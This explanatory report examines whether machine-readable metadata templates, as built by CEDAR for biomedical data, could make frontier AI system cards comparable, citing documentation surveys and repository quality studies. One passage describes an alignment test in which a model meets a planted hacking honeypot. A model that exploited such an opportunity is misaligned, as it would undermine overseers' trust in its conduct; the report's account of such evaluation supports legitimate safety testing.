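# Can metadata templates with controlled vocabularies make frontier AI documentation comparable across developers?

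## What do frontier developers publish about their models, and why is it hard to compare?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them), now publish a great deal about their models, usually in documents that come out around the day of release. These documents cover what a model is for, some of how the company trained it, how it did on tests and what risks the company found. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 of them for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, totalling about 476,000 words.

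Metadata is structured information that describes something else, as a library catalogue entry describes a book. Scientists who want to compare datasets often describe them in templates, which are forms with fixed fields. Many of these fields accept only answers from an agreed list. AI documentation is mostly free text. A structured record would have a single field for the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data stops, and a program could read that field for fifty models at once. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the date (June 2026) is in the last sentence of a section on training data. In the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, it is under "Known Limitations", after a remark about slow responses. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no cutoff date. A person can sort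 this out for three models in a few minutes, but the work quickly becomes tedious with more models, and most other facts about a model are more complicated than its cutoff.

### The documents and their readers

The model card is the oldest of the current formats. It is a document in which a developer describes a model's properties, intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed it in 2019, with set sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations" (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, *Model Cards Revisited*, 2025). Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, adopted the format, which did a lot to spread it. The set sections did not constrain developers much. Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines and looked for them in ten real cards. All ten had information about the quality of training or testing,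 but few described measures to protect the privacy of people in the data.

A system card is a longer release document that also covers safety tests and the safeguards around the model. The argument for it is that risk depends on the whole product, including filters and interfaces, so describing only the model leaves out too much. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. But Meta's 22 system cards explain to general readers how AI systems rank posts on Facebook and Instagram, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for technical reports on a new model's dangers and abilities.

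Training-data disclosures are mostly short passages inside these cards. Anthropic uses one paragraph to say that it trained Fable 5.1 on a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also names its web crawler and says that the crawler follows site owners' instructions about access. OpenAI uses a single sentence for GPT-6 Astra, saying that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

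Finally, the safety-evaluation report describes tests for dangerous abilities and gives the company's judgment of the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI include it in the system card. Google publishes it separately, most recently as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and keeps its model cards brief. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page describes them as "simple, structured overviews".

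Several groups of readers need to compare these documents. A hospital or bank choosing a model to build into its services wants to know which one fails less often on its kind of task, and its lawyers want to know whether the training data exposes it to legal claims. Regulators have to decide whether one company's safety evidence is thinner than its competitors'. Researchers want to know whether a reported gain is real. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat expect the lack of a standard structure to confuse adopters who try to compare products against their own needs and risk tolerance.

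### Three developers side by side

Releases from autumn 2026 show how far the formats have diverged. Anthropic and OpenAI published their September cards two days apart, so the two are fair to compare, although each company has since released a newer model.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | October 2026 |
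| Form | One system card | One system card, with later revisions | A model card and a separate safety report |
| Length | Over 210 pages | Over 70 pages | Over 30 pages for the safety report |
| Main sections, in order | Catastrophic-risk tests, cyber, safeguards, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare, capabilities | Internal deployment, model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability, catastrophic-risk tests | In the safety report: mitigations, then severe risks |

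All three companies test for catastrophic misuse, such as help with building weapons. Anthropic puts these tests first. OpenAI put them tenth in the Astra card, starting on page 71, then moved them close to the front in its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so even someone who reads only OpenAI's cards has to look for them in a new place. Anthropic has been steadier, since the section numbers that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for its November card run in the same order as before.

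The length of a model card is a poor guide to how much the developer has disclosed. Anthropic's card for the earlier Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose writer admits to skipping parts of the card. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the same model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

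Hallucination, a model's habit of stating false things as fact, is a topic that all three developers mention, and one that almost any buyer would ask about. Anthropic treats it as part of alignment, under honesty. It asked the model factual questions with no chance to look anything up, and counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, guessed more often than its predecessor Mythos 5. It got more answers right and more wrong, for a net score slightly lower but within the margin of error. OpenAI gives hallucinations a section of their own, with a single subsection on performance in cases that users had flagged. In the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, Google notes that the model may show general limitations of such models "such as hallucinations" and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. (Flash is Google's lighter line, so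 the comparison is a little unfair to Google.)

A reader can't tell from these documents which of the three models makes things up least. The Anthropic figure is for quiz-style questions, while the OpenAI figure is for conversations in which somebody had already complained, and there is no obvious way to convert one figure into the other.

### What would make two documents comparable

Two documents are comparable when they address the same question, use terms with the same meanings, and are based on measurements made the same way. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and the current cards contain examples of all three failures.

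Developers can use the same benchmark to measure different things. ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, appears in both September cards. Anthropic lists it among its tests of cyber capability, which measure how much the model can break into. OpenAI also uses difficult ExploitGym problems in an alignment test, in which the model meets a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, and ought to leave it alone. A high success rate is therefore worrying in Anthropic's test but reassuring in OpenAI's, and anyone who compared the ExploitGym numbers from the two cards could be comparing hacking ability with good behavior.

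A model's name in a results table can mean different things at different developers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic chooses which of the two to test depending on the context, and states which one it used. "Fable 5.1" therefore means a model together with its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests on challenging prompts, "GPT-6 Astra" means the model with its system-level safeguards off. Refusal rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would therefore measure different things, even if both companies used identical prompts and graders.

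OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. On 22 September OpenAI revised its figures for Astra because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who had copied the launch-day numbers into a comparison would have had to check the card's change log to learn that they were wrong. OpenAI also warns that scores from its own earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, since its policies, graders and datasets change. Comparing scores between companies is harder still. Campsie and colleagues point out that two scores on one benchmark may come from different amounts of reasoning effort, different subsets of the tasks or different software around the model, which can make them hard to compare directly. The comparison tables in the cards don't solve this problem, because Anthropic generally takes other developers'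 figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and reruns the tests itself only in some cases.

Shared headings would help with the first condition but do very little for the other two. This matters when interpreting existing surveys of AI documentation, which mostly examine headings and coverage.

### What the surveys have measured

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names. After grouping those that seemed to mean the same thing, it counted 97 names for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence.

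Only five of the 105 documents came from frontier developers, so these counts describe Hugging Face much more than OpenAI or Anthropic. That limit matters because the numbers are striking and people will probably quote them in support of templates. Varied names are also the mildest form of the problem. A table of synonyms can reconcile 97 names for usage, and Mamirov and colleagues more or less built one when they grouped them, but it can't make a score on quiz questions comparable to a score on flagged conversations.

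The second half of the audit is an automated scoring system. Mamirov and colleagues compiled topics from the EU's AI Act and an academic index and weighted them, assigning 45% of the total weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. For each model and topic, a program searches the public web for relevant documentation. Three language models then label the topic as detailed, mentioned or absent in that documentation, and the system uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

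Several frontier developers scored around 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. Across all fifty models, the largest losses were on deceptive behaviour (148 points), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of those topics is worth four points per model, so the models lost about three quarters of the 200 points available on deceptive behaviour.

The most useful finding is the price, because if coverage can be checked for six cents a model, there is little excuse for not checking it. The scores need more caution. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, so it is unclear how often the three language models agree on a wrong label. They also write of 23 subsections but list 36 in their table of weights. The main limitation is that the system scores only whether a developer covers a topic and in how much detail. Anthropic and OpenAI could both earn full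 marks on hallucinations for the two passages described above, even though the passages can't be compared.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is older and more laborious. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run it since 2023, scoring companies against 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies and found a mean of 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and to what effect.

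The fall from 58 is partly due to changes in the Index's criteria. The Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter, so the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Some of the decline still looks real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%, and the team had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies itself, including Anthropic's.

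The two surveys score xAI, the maker of Grok, very differently. The audit by Mamirov and colleagues gives it about 80%, while the Index by Wan and colleagues gives it 14 out of 100. Timing explains some of the gap, since the Index covered Grok 3 and the audit covered the card for Grok 4.1. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in what the surveys measure. Safety topics make up nearly half of the audit's weight, while 34 of the Index's 100 indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs to training. Campsie and colleagues call the later Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any extensive card, which is hard to reconcile with the audit's score of about 80% for an earlier model.

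The Index is the closest thing developers now have to a common form. Each indicator has a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer, and seven companies filed reports against the list in 2025. This does much to get companies to answer the same questions. But a company earns credit for disclosing enough, whatever terms and methods it used, and the edition took the team a year to produce. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between a model's training data and the tests used to evaluate it, an indicator that bears directly on whether test scores are meaningful.

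## How does a machine-actionable metadata template work?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index standardizes the questions but not the permitted answers. Many scientists standardize both when they describe their datasets, and put them in a file that software can read, called a machine-actionable template. Most of the working examples are about cells, tissues and patients, because biomedical researchers have worked with shared metadata standards for longer than anyone else.

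### The FAIR principles

In 2014 the participants in a small workshop concluded that research data in open repositories should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). Data are interoperable if a program can combine them with data from another source. Funders and publishers quickly adopted the idea. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, requires its grantees to make all their data FAIR, and some journals won't referee a paper unless its data are FAIR. According to *Modeling community standards for metadata as templates makes data FAIR* (Musen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2022), many researchers responded by declaring that their data were FAIR, often wrongly.

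The principles are vague on the points that researchers control, so the mistake is easy to make. Several of the 15 items on the published list concern the repository, such as whether each dataset has a permanent identifier and whether a standard protocol can retrieve it. The items that depend on the researcher concern metadata, which should be "rich" and meet "domain-relevant community standards". The list does not specify how many attributes make a description rich, or whose standards count.

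Several groups have written programs to grade datasets for FAIRness, but different programs give the same dataset different grades. Musen and colleagues suspect that this is because each program handles the subjective items in its own way. Somebody in the field has to write down what its researchers need to know, because a computer can't work out from a dataset alone that people who study tissue samples need to know the preparation medium, while people who study wind turbines don't.

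Many fields had written down what researchers should report, but as prose. CONSORT is a 25-item checklist for reports of clinical trials. MIAME serves the same purpose for experiments with DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. An editor can check a paper against such a list, but a computer can't. Even for an editor, a ticked box shows only that the paper mentions the topic. The automated audit of AI documentation by Mamirov and colleagues has much the same weakness.

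### Fields and groups of fields

The Center for Expanded Data Annotation and Retrieval (CEDAR) at Stanford University builds software that turns these checklists into templates. It began in 2014 as part of a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme. *Knowledge Engineering for Open Science* (Musen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 5,500 people have registered and have made more than 4,700 templates. CEDAR's "template model" is the set of rules for what a template can contain.

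The smallest part of a template is the field, which is one question with a space for the answer. The template's author gives the field a name, some help text and a data type, such as text, number or date. In a tutorial from CEDAR, the first template has a text field for a study's name and a numeric field for the number of participants, and the numeric field won't accept letters. Other types of field take the answer from an outside registry. A computer treats "Stanford", "Stanford University" and "Stanford Univ." as three different institutions, so a field for institutions can draw on the Research Organization Registry, which gives each organisation a single identifier.

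The author also decides whether a field is required and how many answers it can take. Neither setting forces anyone to answer. CEDAR's *Building Basic Templates* explains that a person who leaves a required field empty gets a warning on saving, but can dismiss it and save anyway. If the author sets a minimum of two answers, the form has at least two spaces, and both can stay empty. This is reasonable for scientists who fill in a form over several weeks, but anyone who needs complete records has to add a stricter check when people submit them.

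Related fields can go into an element, CEDAR's word for a reusable group. A phone number and an email address might form a contact information element, which could go inside a larger element for a person. Elements save work and help with comparison, because templates that share an element contain the same questions in that part.

### Choosing the permitted terms

If a text field has no further rules, one person may write "kidney" and another "renal", and a program can't match the two even though they refer to the same organ. A controlled vocabulary solves this with an agreed list of terms that have fixed meanings. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary that also records how its terms relate. For example, Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy, places the liver under "organ". A template's author can use these relations to accept a whole family of terms, such as everything under "organ", without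 listing each one.

CEDAR takes its terms from BioPortal, an open collection of more than a thousand biomedical ontologies. A template author can bind a field to these terms in four ways.

| Source of the terms | Example field | What the field accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A whole ontology | Cell type | Any of the nearly 20,000 terms in the Cell Ontology |
| A branch of an ontology | Organ | The term "organ" in Uberon and everything beneath it |
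| Hand-picked terms | Assay type | Histopathology assay, imaging assay or microscopy assay |
| A value set, meaning a short list that somebody has already curated | Analyte class (the kind of molecule measured) | Any term on the list |

A field can also accept terms from any of several sources. Some fields should stay as free text. A laboratory's own sample number, for instance, has no meaning outside the laboratory, so there is no benefit to putting it in an ontology.

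The hard part is finding the right term. In the CEDAR tutorial that builds the first three of these fields, a search for "organ" returns 500 matches from many ontologies, with slightly different meanings. The template's author has to know that Uberon is the one other biomedical researchers use and that its maintainers keep it up to date. If the author chooses poorly, the field will still work, but it won't match anyone else's records.

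Ontologies also change. Unless a field is tied to a fixed version of its ontology, it accepts whatever terms the current version contains, so two people who fill in the same template a year apart may be choosing from different lists. CEDAR's *Versioned Value Constraints (Preview)* warns that a term from last year may since have been renamed, moved within the hierarchy or made obsolete. The page describes a way to tie a field to one version, but the feature is not yet in production.

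### How software stores the template and the record

CEDAR stores each template in JSON Schema. JSON is a common text format for named values. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, defines JSON Schemas as files that "describe and constrain other JSON documents". The schema for a simple study template requires every record to contain a "Study Name" property and rules out any property that isn't on its list.

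"Required" has two meanings in these files. In the format that CEDAR documents, a record must contain a slot for every field, but the slot can hold an empty value, so a blank form can have a correct structure. A separate setting specifies whether an empty value counts as a fault.

JSON Schema has no way to refer to a branch of an ontology, so CEDAR adds its own notation for permitted terms. A standard JSON Schema checker can confirm that a record has the right structure, but checking that "liver" belongs to Uberon requires software that can process CEDAR's notation and look up the term.

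The filled-in record is in JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which names and values can point to definitions on the web. If a researcher chooses asthma from the Human Disease Ontology, the record contains something like this:

```json
"Disease": {
  "@id": "DOID:2841",
  "rdfs:label": "asthma"
}
```

People read the label, while software uses the identifier, which in a real file is a full web address. Because the address leads back to the ontology, a program can infer facts that nobody typed in. Musen and colleagues give the example of a tissue sample with methanol as its preparation medium. From the identifier for methanol, software can work out that the medium is an alcohol and that it is toxic and highly flammable.

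Field names can have identifiers too. A part of the record called the context can link "PI" in one template and "lead researcher" in another to the same property in a shared vocabulary, so a program can treat the two fields as one. CEDAR encourages template authors to link every field to a shared property but doesn't require it, and its software can generate a new identifier for a field instead. Two templates might then both have a disease field with identical permitted terms, but no shared property that lets a program match the fields. Communities that write separate templates can therefore lose comparability without noticing.

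The record also includes a reference to its template, so nobody has to copy the questions into every file. CEDAR's format is changing. The new specification still separates templates from records, but its files are no longer JSON-LD, and a separate step converts them into linked data.

### Correcting a record

*Toward Total Recall* (Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen, 2025) gives an example of a short record like those in BioSample, a US public repository of descriptions of biological samples. The record lists an age of 67, a sex of female and a tissue of "lung cancer". A human reader can easily understand this, but a researcher who searches for samples with the tissue "lung" will miss the record because lung cancer is a disease, not a tissue.

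CEDAR's template for BioSample restricts the tissue field to terms from Uberon, an anatomy ontology, and the disease field to terms from the Disease Ontology. The record's tissue value, "lung cancer", fails because it is a disease. Sundaram and colleagues gave the record and the template's rules to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to change the record to fit the rules.

| Field | Original record | Corrected record |
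|---|---|---|
| Organism | Absent | Homo sapiens |
| Age | 67 | 67 |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Tissue | Lung cancer | Lung |
| Disease | Absent | Lung cancer |

The template and the language model did different parts of this correction. Any validator with access to Uberon could reject "lung cancer" as a tissue, but moving the phrase to the disease field and replacing it with "lung" required some understanding of the words. The template still made a large difference to the answer. In *Use of a Structured Knowledge Base Enhances Metadata Curation* (2024), GPT-4 tried to correct the same error without a template and changed the tissue to "lung (afflicted with cancer)", which an exact search for "lung" would still miss.

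The corrected record isn't perfect. The rule for age requires a number with a unit, because an amoeba's age might be measured in seconds and a tree's in centuries, but "67" has no unit in either version. GPT-4 added "Homo sapiens", which isn't in the original. It is surely right, since the study covered only human samples. The tissue is a less certain guess, because laboratories also take blood from people with lung cancer, and Sundaram and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes changed a correct "blood" to "lung". Both are valid terms, so either would pass validation.

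### Forms, spreadsheets and validators

The template is a separate file, so several programs can use it. CEDAR's software reads it and generates a web form, where each field with controlled terms becomes a searchable menu. Somebody who types "hepat" into the cell-type field sees "hepatocyte" (a liver cell) and nearby terms, and can't enter terms from outside the Cell Ontology. According to CEDAR's *Filling Out Metadata*, the search doesn't match synonyms, so it helps to know whether a vocabulary uses "human" or "homo sapiens".

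Other websites can show the same form. *Author Once, Publish Everywhere* (O'Connor, Martínez-Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that a repository can build into its own pages. Two general-purpose repositories, Dryad and the Open Science Framework, use it with the same ten unmodified templates from the Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP), an NIH-funded consortium mapping the cells of the healthy human body. When a repository loads a revised template, the form changes without new code.

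Many scientists dislike online forms and prefer spreadsheets, which let them describe a batch of experiments at once. For HuBMAP, CEDAR generates spreadsheets from the same templates, with a column for each field and a row for each experiment. People can override the restrictions on a cell and type what they like, so CEDAR added a validator that compares the finished spreadsheet with the template, flags errors and suggests corrections. *Ensuring Adherence to Standards in Experiment-Related Metadata Entered Via Spreadsheets* (O'Connor, Hardi and Martínez-Romero, 2024) describes how HuBMAP uses the validator.

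FAIRware, a prototype from the same group, checks records that are already in a repository. It first looks for the template's required field names and, if one is missing, for a misspelling of it. It then checks each controlled value against the ontology and proposes the closest match for any value that isn't there. In one HuBMAP record it changed "208 days" to the whole number 208, which loses the unit unless the record gives it elsewhere. Because FAIRware can introduce new mistakes, its developers leave the original records unchanged and store the corrected versions separately.

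The history of MIAME suggests that these tools matter as much as the format behind them. The society that promoted the checklist later wrote a formal data model and an ontology for the same experiments, but neither was widely used at first. Musen and colleagues blame the complexity of both and the lack of easy tools, a problem that eased only when the data model became part of a spreadsheet application.

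### Agreeing on the terms

CEDAR leaves the choice of fields and terms to the people who will use them. If a community already has a checklist, most of the work is turning each item into a field and finding an ontology for the answers. If it doesn't, someone has to bring the experts together to choose the fields and terms.

The GO FAIR Foundation, based in Leiden in the Netherlands, runs Metadata for Machines workshops, where scientists from one area spend one to three days with facilitators and leave with a working template. The foundation had hosted dozens by 2022, on subjects from antimicrobial resistance to wind energy. The slides for GO FAIR US's *M4M Pilot Workshop* (2022) show the usual order of work, with four hours on vocabularies on the first day and four hours on the template on the second. The listed participants included members of OSIRIS-REx, NASA's mission to collect a sample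 from an asteroid.

The organisers advised against inventing a new vocabulary if an existing one would do or could be extended. Each new term needs a label, a definition, a permanent identifier and, unless it is at the top of the hierarchy, a link to a broader term. The vocabulary also needs an open licence, a process for updating it and an accepted way to retire old terms. This is a commitment of several years, which a two-day workshop can only start.

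Musen and colleagues called the workshops "remarkably efficient" in 2022, compared with the months or years that MIAME took. In 2025, Musen and colleagues wrote that the workshops can be arduous and sometimes contentious. Both descriptions could well be true. The workshops are short partly because participants arrive already familiar with reporting guidelines and ready to work intensively, which is hard to expect in a field that has no such guidelines.

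In HuBMAP, a permanent working group of biologists and specialists in knowledge representation drafts each template, tries it in practice and revises it. The group produced about three dozen templates in three years, with more rounds of revision and sometimes more argument than its members would have liked. The setting was about as favourable as one could hope for, since the members were colleagues in a publicly funded consortium with thousands of datasets to describe.

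A template also needs work after it is in use. HuBMAP's *Validating Metadata* tells researchers who can't find a term they need, such as the name of an instrument, to ask the helpdesk, and to plan ahead because adding one takes time. CEDAR offers a quicker option, since a template can include a field where people type both their own question and its answer. Both are free text, so the information is recorded but is hard to compare across records.

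### What the templates can't do

CEDAR's model can't yet express a rule that depends on more than one field. Its templates can require a start date and an end date, but they can't reject a record in which the end comes first. They also can't make questions conditional, though in clinical studies the answer to one question often determines whether the next applies. Similarly, a template for AI documentation could include a field for whether a model's safeguards were on during a test, but it couldn't require a list of the safeguards only when the answer is yes. O'Connor and colleagues plan to add such rules, and Musen and colleagues mention SHACL, an existing language for constraints on linked data, as one way to do it. The problem looks fixable, since the gap is in CEDAR's model and tools rather than in JSON.

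The work of filling in a template is harder to reduce. A detailed template makes a dataset easier to find and an experiment easier to repeat, but somebody has to supply the details and may not have them. Musen and colleagues see a significant risk that template designers will be too ambitious about what counts as "minimal" information. They admit that CEDAR has had a poor reception where scientists felt overwhelmed by how much a template required. In their 2025 paper, they add that scientists will naturally resist extra work if they don't see a direct benefit to themselves.

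## Have templates made scientific records more comparable?

Templates are worth the extra work only if they make records more comparable. The best evidence comes from large public repositories, where anyone can look at what scientists typed. Most of the studies measure whether a value follows the repository's rules or whether a search finds the record, which is narrower than comparability. A record can pass both tests even if its measurements aren't comparable with anyone else's, but software can do very little with a record that fails them.

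### Rules that nobody enforced

BioSample, the US repository of sample descriptions, has had something close to templates since it opened in 2011. Submitters choose one of 104 "packages" based on the type of sample, and each package lists required and optional fields. The package for human samples requires fields such as age, sex and tissue. BioSample also has a dictionary of 452 official field names, and its documentation specifies what kind of value many of them take.

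*The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments* (Gonçalves and Musen, 2019) examines whether people followed these rules. Gonçalves and Musen wrote software to compare the values in 11.4 million records, copied in 2017 from BioSample and its European counterpart, with each repository's own documentation. For BioSample, they tested 60 fields with rules that a program can check unambiguously.

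| Type of field | Example | Values tested | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a short list | Sex | 4,165,320 | 92% |
| Whole number | Taxonomy number of the host animal | 163,535 | 74% |
| Date | Collection date | About 1 million | 74% |
| Ontology term | Disease | 1,976,642 | 32% |
| True or false | Smoker | 7,585 | 27% |

The figure for true-or-false fields slightly overstates the problem, because the test accepted only "true" and "false" and rejected clear answers such as "yes" and "Y". Some people entered "ex-smoker", a sensible answer that a true-or-false field can't record. Another field, "medication code", required a whole number, but people entered drug names, and not one value in the repository was valid. In these cases the form was as much at fault as the answers. Other answers are harder to excuse, such as "Department I of Internal Medicine" in the field for a person's sex.

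The 32% for ontology terms matters most here because these fields are supposed to get different laboratories to use the same terms. The test accepted synonyms as well as official names, but many values still failed for trivial reasons. For example, "Lung_squamous_carcinoma" would have matched a term in the Disease Ontology without its underscores.

Submitters could also add their own fields, and they invented 18,198 names for them. Gonçalves and Musen report that these make up 97.6% of all the names in use but only 15% of the entries, so most of them must be rare. That share depends heavily on which records are counted. *Increasing metadata coverage of SRA BioSample entries* (Klie, Tsui and colleagues, 2021) looked only at samples with sequencing data and found 21.8% of values under official names. In either case, invented names make even common facts hard to find. Gonçalves and Musen found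 33 different names for a sample's age, and a researcher who wants all the samples from older patients has to guess every one.

Surprisingly, about 85% of BioSample records used the "Generic" package, which has no requirements. How the records were submitted may explain this better than submitters' preferences, the explanation Gonçalves and Musen gave. According to their earlier paper, *Metadata in the BioSample Online Repository are Impaired by Numerous Anomalies* (Gonçalves, O'Connor and colleagues, 2017), the web forms don't offer the Generic package, and those records came from other repositories or through programming interfaces with looser rules.

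People who chose a specific package produced worse records than others did for every type of field except dates, where the difference was about one percentage point. The gap was large for true-or-false fields, short lists and whole numbers. Gonçalves and Musen had expected these people to produce better records, since they had gone to more trouble.

This wasn't a controlled comparison. Specific packages cover different kinds of samples and have different fields, and some of the Generic records may have come from databases with their own curators. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a list of required fields is enough to improve what submitters enter. BioSample specified which fields to fill in but did little to check the entries, and asking for more information without checking it may produce more bad values.

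The European repository, BioSamples, does check some of its records. Its curators use software that maps free text to ontology terms, and 87% of its values for organism and 90% for sex were valid. Gonçalves and Musen conclude that curation works, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The 90% for sex is no better than the 92% across short-list fields in the US repository, which is uncurated. The European repository defines only three fields. The other 89% of entries used field names that submitters had invented, and nobody checked the values in those entries.

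The problem has persisted since 2017. *Tier-based standards for FAIR sequence data and metadata sharing in microbiome research*, from 2025, examined 42 microbiome studies with data in the public sequence archives. Only half used the discipline's own metadata standard. Of the 220 metadata fields found across the studies, only 16 contained an answer in every study.

### Repositories that reject bad records

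By contrast, ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, has both a legal mandate and strict software. US law requires sponsors to register trials of regulated drugs and devices. The web form shows errors as sponsors type, and they must fix these before they can submit the record for review. They can't add their own fields.

Miron, Gonçalves and Musen (2020), in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 302,091 records from the registry. Every true-or-false value, whole number, date and age had the right type. Some of this is almost automatic, because a person choosing between "yes" and "no" can't enter anything else, which is a good argument for building such rules into the form.

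The same sponsors did much worse on fields where the software did not enforce a standard. The documentation recommends terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a standard medical vocabulary, for the condition under study, but the form accepts any text. Only 62% of conditions exactly matched a MeSH term. The form also provides a suggested layout for the rules on who can join a trial but does not enforce it, and 61% of records followed it. Comparing fields within one form gives better evidence than comparing repositories, because the people, the law and the form are the same and only the enforcement differs.

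Enforcement also reduced missing answers. About 12% of trials that began before January 2017, when a stricter federal rule took effect, didn't report how many groups their participants were divided into, compared with 0.6% of later trials. Miron and colleagues attribute the near-complete records after 2017 to software that blocks submissions with missing fields. They also found that trials led by the US National Institutes of Health had significantly more missing values than trials led by companies.

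Even a strict register can leave trial results hard to compare. *Second thoughts on the final rule*, a 2017 analysis of ClinicalTrials.gov, found that many sponsors failed to post their results, and that those who did described participants in formats too varied for practical automated comparison across trials.

Archives that store genetic sequences also provide some before-and-after evidence. Under an international agreement, they began to require the country and date of collection for every new sample. Submitters who can't supply one must choose a reason from a fixed list. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2023* (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, 2023) compares the four months before the change with the four months after. The share of samples with a country rose from 70% to 92%, and the share with a date rose from 52% to 91%. *DDBJ update in 2025* reports a similar rise for countries at the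 Japanese archive, from 71.2% in the year before the rule to 90.9% in the year after.

Neither archive had a control group, and according to the Japanese report, the mix of samples changes from year to year. Still, both archives had rises of about 20 points for the same field after the same rule, and it's difficult to think of another cause. The list of reasons seems a particularly good idea, because it lets readers tell a deliberate gap from a forgotten one.

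Despite these results, some repositories don't enforce their rules, usually to avoid burdening scientists. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (2026) reports that the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a large US repository of gene activity data, keeps its standards deliberately flexible and doesn't strictly enforce them, to spare submitters effort. *How far are we from the era of big data in transcriptomics?* (2025) describes newer GEO templates with drop-down menus for some fields, but these don't change existing records.

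### Repairing old records with GPT-4

If a language model can repair old records, repositories could have standard terms without asking scientists to do more work. CEDAR's developers at Stanford have tested this in several studies. The earliest, *Structured Knowledge Base Enhances Effective Use of Large Language Models* (Sundaram, Solomon and colleagues, 2024), used 200 BioSample records that mentioned lung cancer. GPT-4 corrected each record twice, once unaided and once with CEDAR's BioSample template in the prompt.

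The researchers used a program to check whether the values for tissue, disease and cell type matched the right ontologies. The share that did rose from 40% in the original records to 77% with the template. Three of the study's authors also read every field of every record. By their count, the share of correct fields rose from 79% to 97% with the template, but only to 80% with GPT-4 alone.

The jump to 97% exaggerates the improvement, though the average number of errors per record did fall by about half, from 1.64 to 0.85. The percentage rose so far partly because the template adds fields, and each extra field without an error improves the score. In the study's printed example, several of the added fields contain only "NA". The three reviewers agreed only weakly with each other (correlations of 0.33 to 0.46), but all of them preferred the records made with the template.

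The comparison with unaided GPT-4 isn't quite fair either. It was told to make sure that the names and values "make sense", but not which standard to follow, so a model that had seen the rules would be expected to follow them better.

In the larger study, of 4,800 records, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether corrected records are easier to find. Half the records came from BioSample and half from GEO, and all were related to lung, liver or ovarian cancer. They searched the tissue field for "lung", "liver", "ovary" and "blood" and measured recall, the share of relevant records that a search finds. This time they also tested GPT-4 with BioSample's data dictionary, which describes the fields in ordinary text, in place of the template, as a fairer comparison.

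| Version of the records | BioSample recall | GEO recall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| GPT-4 with data dictionary, 2025 preprint | 44% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4 with data dictionary, 2026 journal version | 21% | 3% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with CEDAR template, both versions | 82% | 44% | 63% |

The data dictionary's results changed a great deal between the preprint by Sundaram and colleagues and the journal version. In the preprint, the dictionary gave about 45% of the template's improvement. In the journal version, it made almost no difference to BioSample records and made GEO records much worse. The template's scores stayed the same, but the journal version no longer reports a statistically significant improvement for GEO. The 38% figure still appears in the preprint, and anyone who quotes it should use the journal version's figures instead.

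The search favours the template. It counted a record as found only if the tissue field exactly matched the search term, so a record with "lung tissue" was a miss. The template pushes GPT-4 towards the plain ontology term, "lung", which is also the search term. With the dictionary, GPT-4 changed one record's tissue to "NSCLC tumor" (non-small cell lung cancer), which is informative to a doctor but counts as a miss.

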